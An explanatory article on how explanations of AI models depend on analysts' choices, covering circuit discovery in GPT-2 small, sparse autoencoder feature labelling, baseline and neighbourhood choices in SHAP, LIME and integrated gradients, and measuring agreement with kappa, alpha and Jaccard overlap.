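# Explanations of AI models that depend on the analyst's judgement: reproducibility, bias and alternatives

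## What it means for an explanation to depend on who made it

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output. It may identify the parts of the input that mattered, or describe the components inside the model that produced the output. These components emerge in training and are not written by developers, so an analyst has to find them with a tool and interpret the results. Most methods leave some decisions to the analyst. An explanation depends on who made it if a different but equally defensible decision would have led to a different conclusion.

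Suppose two analysts use the same software to trace the computations of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model reads "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" and continues with "Anna", and each analyst must explain why. The first attributes the answer to a large, spread-out set of components, mostly in the early layers (a layer is one stage of the computation between input and output). The second attributes it to a small set of components, mostly in the late layers. Neither has made a mistake, since each used settings that other researchers have published.

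These two answers come from a real experiment. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed this model on this kind of sentence under 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced an answer, 41.1% gave the first analyst's account and 28.5% gave the second's. The preprint has a single author and covers one model and one task, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere, but they show that competent analysts using ordinary tools can reach different answers.

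### The parts of a model that analysts describe

The words of the prompt are the model's input variables, as income and age might be for a credit-scoring model. The model turns the words into numbers and transforms those numbers layer by layer. Activations are the numbers a given input produces along the way. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

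GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and its layers contain 144 attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, one head could carry "Anna" from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model predicts the next word.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a unit inside the model, or a direction (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons), that an analyst takes to represent something. The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewriting loses information.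 Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and its language modelling dropped to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The dictionary also depends on the text the analyst trains the autoencoder on, so the analyst's decisions affect the features before anyone names them.

Researchers describe how a model's components work together by drawing a graph. Components are the nodes, and an edge connects two components when the output of one feeds into the other. In Mahale's version of GPT-2 small, the graph has 32,491 edges. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as a part of this graph "hypothesized to implement a specific behavior". The usual test is ablation, in which the analyst replaces a component's activity with zero, with an average, or with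 its value on another input (say, the same sentence with different names) and checks whether the model still answers "Anna". The analyst also has to choose how to score that check, and Lan and colleagues warn that switching from raw output scores to probabilities can change which components rank as important.

### Choices before and after the result

An analyst makes some choices before seeing any results. In the Anna example, these are the test sentences, the search method, the replacement value for ablation and the cut-off below which an edge is dropped from the circuit. After seeing results, the analyst chooses which components to examine more closely, what to call them and which findings to report. One complete set of choices, from data to cut-off, is called a specification.

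The two kinds of choice call for different treatment. An analyst can write down a cut-off in advance, a colleague can copy it, and a computer can try all the alternatives. These things are harder to do for the decision to call an attention head a "name mover". The analyst makes that decision in response to the result, so their expectations can influence it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers doing this part of a circuit analysis usually form a hunch about a component, design an experiment for it, revise the hunch, and continue until they are satisfied. Their papers then present the final description and rarely show the steps that led to it.

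In practice, choices fixed at the start are hard to separate from choices made after seeing the result. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed nine scientists about the data analysis behind one of their published studies. One had applied a filter, seen anomalous results and then applied a stricter filter. On paper, the stricter filter looks like a setting fixed at the start. When the scientists talked about trying alternatives, 45% of the instances that the interviewers coded involved looking for a desired result, while 9% involved systematically comparing all reasonable options. The scientists were volunteers, mostly junior and mostly from one field, so the interviews cannot show how common this is in general, and they were not intended to measure that. Still, a choice that the analyst revises after seeing the outcome belongs with the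 choices made after the result, wherever it appears in the methods section.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. In the roughly 30 journal articles it examined, some authors discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others set the cutoff at 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or removed the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the more favourable result.

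"False-Positive Psychology" simulated data with no effect in it and counted how often at least one of several permissible analyses found an effect at the conventional 5% level. A choice between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate of false findings to 9.5%. When researchers could also add participants, control for gender and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%. The paper also reports a real experiment in which students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard a different song, a statistically significant difference. Researchers can produce such results without cheating if it is unclear which analysis is right and they want to find an effect.

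Explanations of AI models seldom end in a significance test, so these percentages do not carry over, but the problem has the same structure. One of the simulated researchers started with ten observations per condition, checked for significance after adding each new observation per condition, and stopped once the result was significant. This procedure found a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. An analyst who refines an explanation of a circuit until it feels satisfying follows a similar stopping rule, based on plausibility instead of significance. There are also more options to choose from. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices of prompt, model, sampling settings and metric multiply, and that many of them have no principled default.

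### Repeatable, reproducible, replicated

An analysis is repeatable if the same code with the same settings gives the same output. It is reproducible if another analyst who follows the written procedure reaches the same conclusion. A finding replicates if it also holds on new data or in a new model.

The definition of "reproducible" used here follows Gundersen (2020). *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* requires the conclusion to be the same but allows the underlying numbers to differ. It counts three outcomes as reproduction, from closest to least close: a second analyst recovers exactly the same circuit, finds different edges but reaches the same reading through the same analysis, or finds different edges and analyses them differently but still reaches the same conclusion. Running the original program again on the same hardware does not count, because it means "only that someone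 else pushes a button".

Authors define these terms differently, so readers should check which meaning is intended. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is close to repeatability as defined above. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the Association for Computing Machinery announced that it had swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". A badge or checklist that certifies a paper as reproducible may therefore certify only a successful rerun.

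Publishing code makes an analysis repeatable at best. If the two analysts both release their scripts, anyone can repeat both analyses, but the first will still give early layers and the second late layers. Each script contains the cut-off as a number, without the reason for it or the values that the analyst tried and dropped. The analyst also typed in the names of the components, so a rerun returns the same names whether or not a second person would have chosen them.

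An analysis may not even be repeatable when its code is released. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the code large platforms release routinely lacks configurations and tuning procedures, and that outsiders cannot confirm that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Releasing code still helps, because a second analyst may be unable to start without it, but it does not show whether someone else would have reached the same conclusion.

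### Measuring agreement between analysts

One can test whether an explanation depends on who made it by giving two analysts the same material and comparing their results. The percentage of verdicts they share is misleading on its own, because some agreement happens by chance. For example, if two analysts each call 90 of the same 100 features interpretable and give the same verdict on 82, they agree only as often as expected if each had picked 90 features at random.

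| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| A: not interpretable | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 82% sounds respectable. But two people who hand out "interpretable" at random nine times in ten will both say it on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of features, and will both withhold it on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone predicts 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

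kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the analysts had agreed on 96 features and their totals had stayed the same, kappa would be 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would give.

A kappa of 0 does not prove that the analysts were guessing. With so few features in the "not interpretable" column, they had little chance to show skill, and changing a handful of verdicts would change kappa considerably. A more evenly split sample would be a better test.

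Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two analysts who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of analysts, to missing verdicts and to ratings on a scale. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.005, which is effectively zero.

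Correcting for chance agreement can completely change how a result is interpreted. Mahale compared pairs of circuits by checking whether each got the right answer on each sentence. The two circuits' results matched 60% of the time, but kappa was 0.015. The circuits were right on similar fractions of the sentences, but they were right on the same sentences hardly more often than chance would predict.

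Circuits are sets of edges, and the usual measure of similarity between sets is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10 edges that share 2 have 18 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. A large difference in size also lowers the overlap. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 10/100, although the two do not conflict.

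Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance, so it needs to be compared with the overlap between random circuits. In Mahale's experiment, the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4% and the mean was 14%. Two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would overlap by about 0.3%. The mean is roughly 45 times that, but most pairs still shared very few of their edges.

### Which differences matter

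Two analysts can give different explanations without contradicting each other. If one writes "late layers" and the other lists particular heads in those layers, the second account refines the first. The practical test is whether both statements could be true of the same model. "Mostly early layers" and "mostly late layers" could not, at least when both claim to describe the main mechanism behind the same behaviour. Published explanations can also conflict. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of one mechanism, and a third had to reconcile them.

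The test is harder to apply to circuits. Other researchers have found structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation, so a low Jaccard overlap might be harmless variety. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same sentences, and that the kappa of 0.015 rules this out. This is reasonable but not conclusive. The smallest circuits got only about half the sentences right, so much of their success may be noise. At the largest sizes nearly every verdict is "correct", and kappa is not very informative when verdicts are that lopsided. The contradiction between early and late layers in the written claims remains either way.

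Contradictions can arise from random scatter or from bias in one direction. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which 29 teams analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and reached considerably different conclusions. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences. That looks like random scatter, and collecting more analyses shows how wide it is. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gives an example of bias. AI systems tested the same hypothesis on the same dataset, while the experimenters varied the assigned persona and the underlying model. Changing either one shifted the results systematically, even among analyses that had passed a quality check.

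Adding analysts does not remove a bias they all share, and measuring their agreement cannot detect it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that people who interpret a component from the inputs that activate it most may project human concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. For example, two analysts who both expect to find a feature for politeness can independently give a feature that label, even though it tracks something neither has a word for.

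## Choosing an attribution method and its settings

An attribution explains one output of a model by scoring its inputs. For a loan applicant's credit score, it might assign +40 points to income and −25 to a missed payment. The analyst chooses the attribution method and its settings, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of the variables. This role for judgement is easy to overlook, because software computes the scores and the analyst has nothing to name, which makes attributions seem to leave less to judgement than features or circuits do.

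Three popular methods are SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. SHAP and LIME only need to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work even on a model that an outsider can query but not inspect. Integrated gradients also needs the model's gradients. A gradient measures how steeply the output rises or falls when one input variable changes slightly.

### SHAP and the baseline

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It applies a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, a reference input that the analyst chooses. The method starts from the baseline, switches the variables to their actual values one at a time, and credits each variable with the resulting change in output. That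 change can depend on which variables were switched earlier, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

With two variables there are two orders, and the formula is short:

credit for x1 = ½ × [f(x1 only) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(x2 only)]

"x1 only" means that x1 has its actual value and x2 has its baseline value. Swapping x1 and x2 gives the credit for x2. The two credits always add up to f(both) − f(neither).

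Suppose the model multiplies its inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2, and the actual input is (2, 3). The output is 6.

| Baseline | f(neither) | f(x1 only) | f(x2 only) | f(both) | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Let x1 be hours worked and x2 the hourly wage, so the output is pay. The baseline (0, 3) is a colleague on the same wage who did not work, so the whole difference in pay comes from the hours. The baseline (2, 0) is a volunteer who worked the same hours without pay, so the whole difference comes from the wage. Against (0, 0), the two variables share the credit equally, because neither produces any pay without the other. The arithmetic is right in all three cases, and the attributions differ because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

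Analysts usually give SHAP a sample of background data instead of a single baseline. SHAP then averages over the rows of the sample, so the mix of rows affects the attributions. If the sample has equal numbers of idle colleagues and volunteers, hours and wage get 3 each. If three quarters of the rows are idle colleagues, hours get 4.5 and wage gets 1.5.

When input variables are correlated, mixing actual and background values can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The analyst can either accept these combinations or fill in missing variables only with values that fit the known ones. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Both equal 2 for the input being explained and average 0 in the background data. Accepting impossible combinations gives x1 a credit of 2 and x2 a credit of 0. Excluding them gives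 each variable a credit of 1, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output, so x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a dispute over whether to mix variables' values freely or use only realistic combinations. One group of researchers recommends free mixing for almost all purposes, because they think using realistic combinations confuses correlation with causation. Another group prefers realistic combinations for risk management, because free mixing tests the model on cases that never occur. The two options give the same result only when the variables are independent. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state in every paper which option they used.

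The number of combinations doubles with each added variable. With more than about 20 variables, the software generally has to sample the combinations, so the analyst also has to choose the number of samples. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because they have a faster exact algorithm.

### LIME and the neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the model near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution.

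The analyst decides how wide the neighbourhood is, meaning how much a copy can differ from the original before the method ignores it. For example, suppose a model approves every applicant with an income above 30,000, and the analyst wants to explain its decision about an applicant who earns 40,000. If the copies' incomes stay within 5,000 of the applicant's, the model approves all of them and the coefficient for income is zero. If they vary by up to 20,000 in either direction, the model rejects some of the copies and the coefficient is positive. The analyst can use a narrow neighbourhood to find out whether a small pay cut would change the decision, or a wide one to find out whether income matters at all.

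LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs can differ. In a fraud-detection experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) used SHAP with default settings but had to fix LIME's random seed and set the number of copies to 5,000. Fixing the seed only makes the result repeatable. Using more copies helps more, because the result then depends less on the seed.

Even with perfect sampling, LIME and SHAP measure different things. In the pay example, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood around (2, 3) gives coefficients of about 3 for hours and 2 for the wage, meaning that one more hour adds 3 to the pay and one more unit of wage adds 2. SHAP with the baseline (0, 0) gives each input 3, its share of the total pay.

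### Integrated gradients and the path

A gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, so the variable looks almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input:

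credit for a variable = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

By default, the path is a straight line. In the pay example, the gradient with respect to hours is the wage. The wage averages 1.5 on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), so the attribution to hours is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to the wage is the number of hours, which averages 1, so the attribution to the wage is 3 × 1 = 3.

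Other paths between the same two points give the same total of 6 but can split it differently. If the path first raises the hours to 2 while the wage is still 0, the pay stays at 0, so none of it is attributed to hours. Raising the wage from 0 to 3 then adds 6, all of which is attributed to the wage. Raising the wage first attributes all 6 to hours. The usual argument for the straight line is that it treats interchangeable variables alike. Some variants use a different path, for example one that gradually sharpens a blurred image.

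Integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. A variable whose actual value equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Many implementations use a baseline of zeros, which for an image usually means a black picture. Black pixels then get zero attribution, even if the model recognises the object by its black parts.

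### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom already used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement between the methods. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

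Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top k variables of two explanations. The simplest is the share of variables that appear in both lists, and the stricter ones also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. If one explanation's top three are income, debt and age, and another's are debt, income and job tenure, they share two of three variables but none in the same position. Agreement is then 67% on the simplest measure and 0% on those that require the same rank. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a set of variables that the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs in the same order.

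The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and images. For a model trained on the seven input variables in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For news text, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

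Sampling noise is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, since the researchers increased the number of samples until the results settled and computed the SHAP values for COMPAS exactly. The pattern on COMPAS suggests that the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with their smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input value, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a variable, and the second also takes into account the variable's size or its distance from a baseline.

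The simplest measure, the raw overlap between lists of top variables, can mislead when a dataset has few variables. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven COMPAS variables. Two lists of five drawn from seven variables must share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their variables on average. Raw overlap therefore needs the same correction for chance as agreement between analysts.

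Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. Some justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of respondents used arbitrary heuristics or did not know how to resolve disagreements, comes from only the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The figure is weak evidence about the profession, but no participant described an established procedure.

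Choosing an attribution method by intuition is risky, because an analyst who rejects surprising attributions will never learn that the model does something surprising. How much an explanation helps its users is also an unreliable guide. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) asked 796 online workers to pick the more accurate of two models from their explanations. Workers were right 61.6% of the time when they saw SHAP attributions and 54.8% of the time when they saw random numbers presented as attributions.

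Jesus and colleagues found similar disagreement in a working fraud-detection system. The model used 111 input variables, and each method showed analysts the six with the largest scores. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a tool for tree-based models, shared 53% of their variables. LIME shared 41% with SHAP and 23.5%, or between one and two of the six, with TreeInterpreter. Two random selections would share about 5%, so chance clearly doesn't explain the overlap. Some of it, however, may only reflect a method's tendency to select the same variables repeatedly. LIME selected only 34 of the 111 variables, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations.

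The cut-off at six also affects these percentages. A variable that ranks sixth with one method and seventh with another counts as a disagreement, even if its scores are nearly the same. The experiment could not settle which method was right. Three fraud analysts reviewed 300 transactions with each method, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods.

### Remedies

Both of those studies are several years old, but *XALIGN*, an October 2026 paper about a tool for comparing explanations visually, reports that users still lack a streamlined way to understand why methods differ. It also argues that disagreement between methods offers insight into the model, which is a reason to investigate the disagreement before trying to remove it.

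*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) reduces disagreement between attribution methods by dividing the data into regions where they give similar answers. In one of its examples, the effect of x1 is 3 × x1 × x2, and x2 is equally often 1 and −1. A method that averages over x2 gives x1 no effect, while a method that counts interactions gives it a large one. If the analyst splits the data by x2, both methods give 3 × x1 in one half and −3 × x1 in the other. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, three rounds of splitting left 2% to 16% of the original disagreement, measured on data not used to choose the regions.

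This agreement is somewhat meaningful, because the split shows where and why the methods diverged. However, the main result covers only one dataset, and none of the comparisons was between LIME and SHAP. Herbinger and colleagues add that smoothly varying effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. The analyst also has to decide how many splits to allow, and restricting the background data to one region changes the comparison on which the attribution is based.

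Averaging is a simpler proposal, and it is sensible for repeated runs of LIME, which estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance, but not for methods that answer different questions. In the pay example, the average of (6, 0) and (0, 6) is (3, 3), which is wrong for both the comparison with the idle colleague and the comparison with the volunteer. The average also depends on which methods the analyst includes. For example, including both plain gradients and their smoothed version counts nearly the same measurement twice. Two teams that average the same methods will agree even if the result is wrong.

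A more cautious way to combine explanations is to keep only the rankings that all of them share. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier proposal of this kind for explanations of different, equally good models. In the pay example, this method would not rank hours and wage against each other, which is less satisfying than an average but does not hide the conflict.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. During training, they penalise it for wrong predictions and for low correlation between two attribution methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of variable pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not targeted in training, for example from 56% to 79% between LIME and smoothed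 gradients. The models lost some accuracy but stayed more accurate than a linear model.

Consensus training could raise agreement by making every attribution equally uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added variables of random noise to the data. On an electricity dataset, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training, compared with over 98% for random rankings. The attributions were therefore not simply random, but this does not show that the useful variables are ranked correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no true attributions to compare with.

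Consensus training also cannot remove the choice of baseline. It makes models more nearly linear, but attributions depend on the baseline even in a perfectly linear model. For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 at (2, 3), SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly if they use the same baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), both attribute 2 to x1 and 3 to x2, so x2 ranks higher. With (0, 3), both attribute 2 to x1 and 0 to x2, so x1 ranks higher. An analyst who sees the two methods agree could easily miss that the baseline decided the ranking.

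Consensus training also does not explain a model that is already in use, because it produces a different model. Even if the two models' predictions closely match, the new model's attributions may not hold for the original. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* finds that models whose predictions agree can still have different attributions.

Tests offer limited help when attributions disagree. Randomisation tests can detect methods whose output barely depends on the model, but they cannot rank the methods that pass. Another common test deletes the variables with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. As in ablation, the analyst has to choose a replacement value. In the pay example, if the replacement values come from (0, 3), deleting the hours lowers the output by 6 and deleting the wage changes nothing, matching the attribution computed with (0, 3). Replacement values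 from (2, 0) support the opposite attribution. A deletion test that uses the same baseline as the attribution therefore gives little evidence about whether that baseline was a good choice.

The remaining remedy is to choose a baseline that suits the question. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares settings for explaining flood detection in radar images, cites this advice from earlier work in the geosciences. A rejected loan applicant who asks why others got a loan needs a comparison with approved applicants. A bank that wants to know why an applicant's score is below average needs a comparison with a sample of all applicants. Sarpong and Commey likewise accept that the result changes with the baseline, but they consider it a fault not to state the baseline or to present one attribution as the only valid one.

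Unlike averaging or consensus training, this can make an attribution correct, in the sense that it answers a stated question. It does not make all analysts agree, and it should not, since the applicant and the bank want to know different things. Two analysts with the same question can still differ over which approved applicants to include or how to handle correlated variables, so they need to write those decisions down too. They also need to state the question before seeing any results, because otherwise they could try several baselines and word the question to suit the most striking result.

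## Naming what a neuron or feature represents

Unlike input variables, the neurons and features inside a model have no names, so an analyst has to supply them. The analyst usually runs the model on a large collection of texts or images, picks out those that activate the feature most, looks for what they have in common, writes a label, and tests whether the label predicts when the feature is active on new examples. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" represents mathematics, and one that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" represents typos. Many features are harder to label, and the analyst has to make choices at every step.

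### Choices in writing a label

A label depends on the dataset, because an analyst can only notice patterns that the examples contain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined a feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature data, had 45 activating examples for it, mostly of the English word "the". The researchers fed almost all of the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) into it one at a time. The feature responded to 22 of them, including the Italian "Nella" and "Nei", and none of the 22 appeared in the 45 examples. An analyst with only the website's examples would probably have written a label about "the".

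Testing single tokens also misses responses that depend on preceding words. Another feature responded to no token on its own, but it responded to 39 tokens, such as "flawless" and "soundness", when they came after "Despite".

The analyst also decides how general the label should be. For the feature with the Italian words, the researchers found related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, which suggests a label like "words for 'in the' in several languages". Their most specific label mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", yet it perfectly predicted when the feature would be active and when it would not in the test. A label can therefore pass a test despite omitting part of what the feature responds to, if no test example covers that part.

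The label an analyst chooses can also depend on how many examples they read and how much of the activation range those examples cover. Suppose a feature is most active on "Paris" and less active on other capitals. An analyst who reads the 15 strongest examples will call it "Paris", while one who samples the whole range will call it "capital cities". Kim and colleagues took 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range. Weak activations can be noise, so a wider sample does not always give a better label.

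An analyst may notice that a label is inaccurate only after reading a neighbouring feature. One expert who tested DECODE found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature was active only on "state". The label "words starting with 'sta'" fits nearly all of the first feature's examples, and an analyst would find the exception only by comparing the two features.

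An analyst can label a feature by what activates it or by what it does to the output, so two analysts can give one feature different labels and both be right. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "tourism" and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write "Malibu" or "Kauai". They compared what activates a feature with its effect on the output for 215 features, and classified only 29.3% as expressing the same concept in both. In 63.7% the two concepts differed but were recognisably connected, and in the remaining 7% the researchers found no supported connection.

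### How far people agree

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILANNOTATIONS, the largest collection of independently written labels, which describes about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. For each neuron, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. Each worker summarised those regions in one sentence, which took about 30 seconds.

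For some neurons, the three answers were nearly the same, such as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another neuron, they were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Average agreement across the models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. These scores are not comparable with kappa or alpha, and they mix differences in wording with differences in interpretation. "Long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" could describe the same pictures, but only the first implies that the neuron would respond to a garden hose.

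More recent studies have asked people to rate existing descriptions, and their results seem to conflict. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores statistics about a model's components in records called Manifestation Units. A language model uses the records to answer questions such as which components respond to smiling. Nine evaluators, from beginners to experts, made 315 ratings of its answers about an image model trained on faces. They rated seven qualities, including correctness and trustworthiness, on a five-point scale. Agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.021), yet 78.4% of paired ratings were within one point of each other.

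Chouman and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in strictness. Experts' ratings averaged 3.76 and beginners' averaged 4.17, a difference that lowers alpha even if everyone ranks the items in the same order. On this reading, the within-one-point figure shows strong practical agreement.

However, evaluators who ignore the answers can produce the same figure. Suppose each evaluator picks ratings at random, with a 35% chance of a 5, 40% of a 4, 20% of a 3 and 5% of a 2. The average rating is then 4.05, two evaluators match exactly 32.5% of the time, and they are within one point 78.5% of the time. The study's figures were 4.01, 32.1% and 78.4%. This invented distribution shows that agreement within one point means little when most ratings are 4 or 5.

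The evidence for a shared ranking is also weak. Chouman and colleagues cite Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on a ranking to 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.260 here and 0.083 in a second set of ratings, and it measured whether evaluators ranked the seven qualities alike, not whether they preferred the same answers. Subtracting each evaluator's average and recomputing alpha would be a more direct test. If strictness is the explanation, alpha should rise sharply.

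Liu, Li and colleagues got a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.841. Two researchers with experience in interpreting SAEs rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features from 1 to 5, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Each interpretation linked what activates a feature to its effect on the output. The kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

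Part of the contrast comes from the samples. Liu, Li and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores, while most of the answers in the Manifestation Unit study received good ratings. Kappa and alpha are lower when the ratings have a narrow spread, as they are with lopsided yes-or-no verdicts. For example, if two raters match on half of the items and differ by one point on the other half, their average squared difference is 0.5, and that same disagreement gives a lower kappa or alpha when the ratings are narrowly spread than when they are widely spread.

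| Ratings | Squared difference expected by chance | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875 |
| Half 4s and half 5s | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0 |

The raters are equally close in both rows, and only the spread of the ratings differs.

The raters and the questions also differed. Two specialists judged whether a particular interpretation was plausible, and they have more in common than the nine people of mixed experience who judged whether an answer was trustworthy. When the same two specialists sorted each feature by the relation between its input and output (same concept, connected concepts or no connection), they agreed on 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. The finding that only 29.3% of features express the same concept in their input and output uses these categories, so another team might get a noticeably different percentage.

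Neither study shows that two people would independently write the same label. It is easier to agree that a given description is plausible than to come up with the same one, and a rater who has read one plausible description may not think of others.

### When many features share a label

Analysts can agree on a label that does not distinguish the feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

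The experts noted that some of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" are active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. The labels, which averaged three words, were too short to include such details. An analyst who reads only the label cannot tell which of the 101 features a claim is about, and could easily treat them all as one mechanism.

McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of 722 features takes log2(722) = 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, which is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

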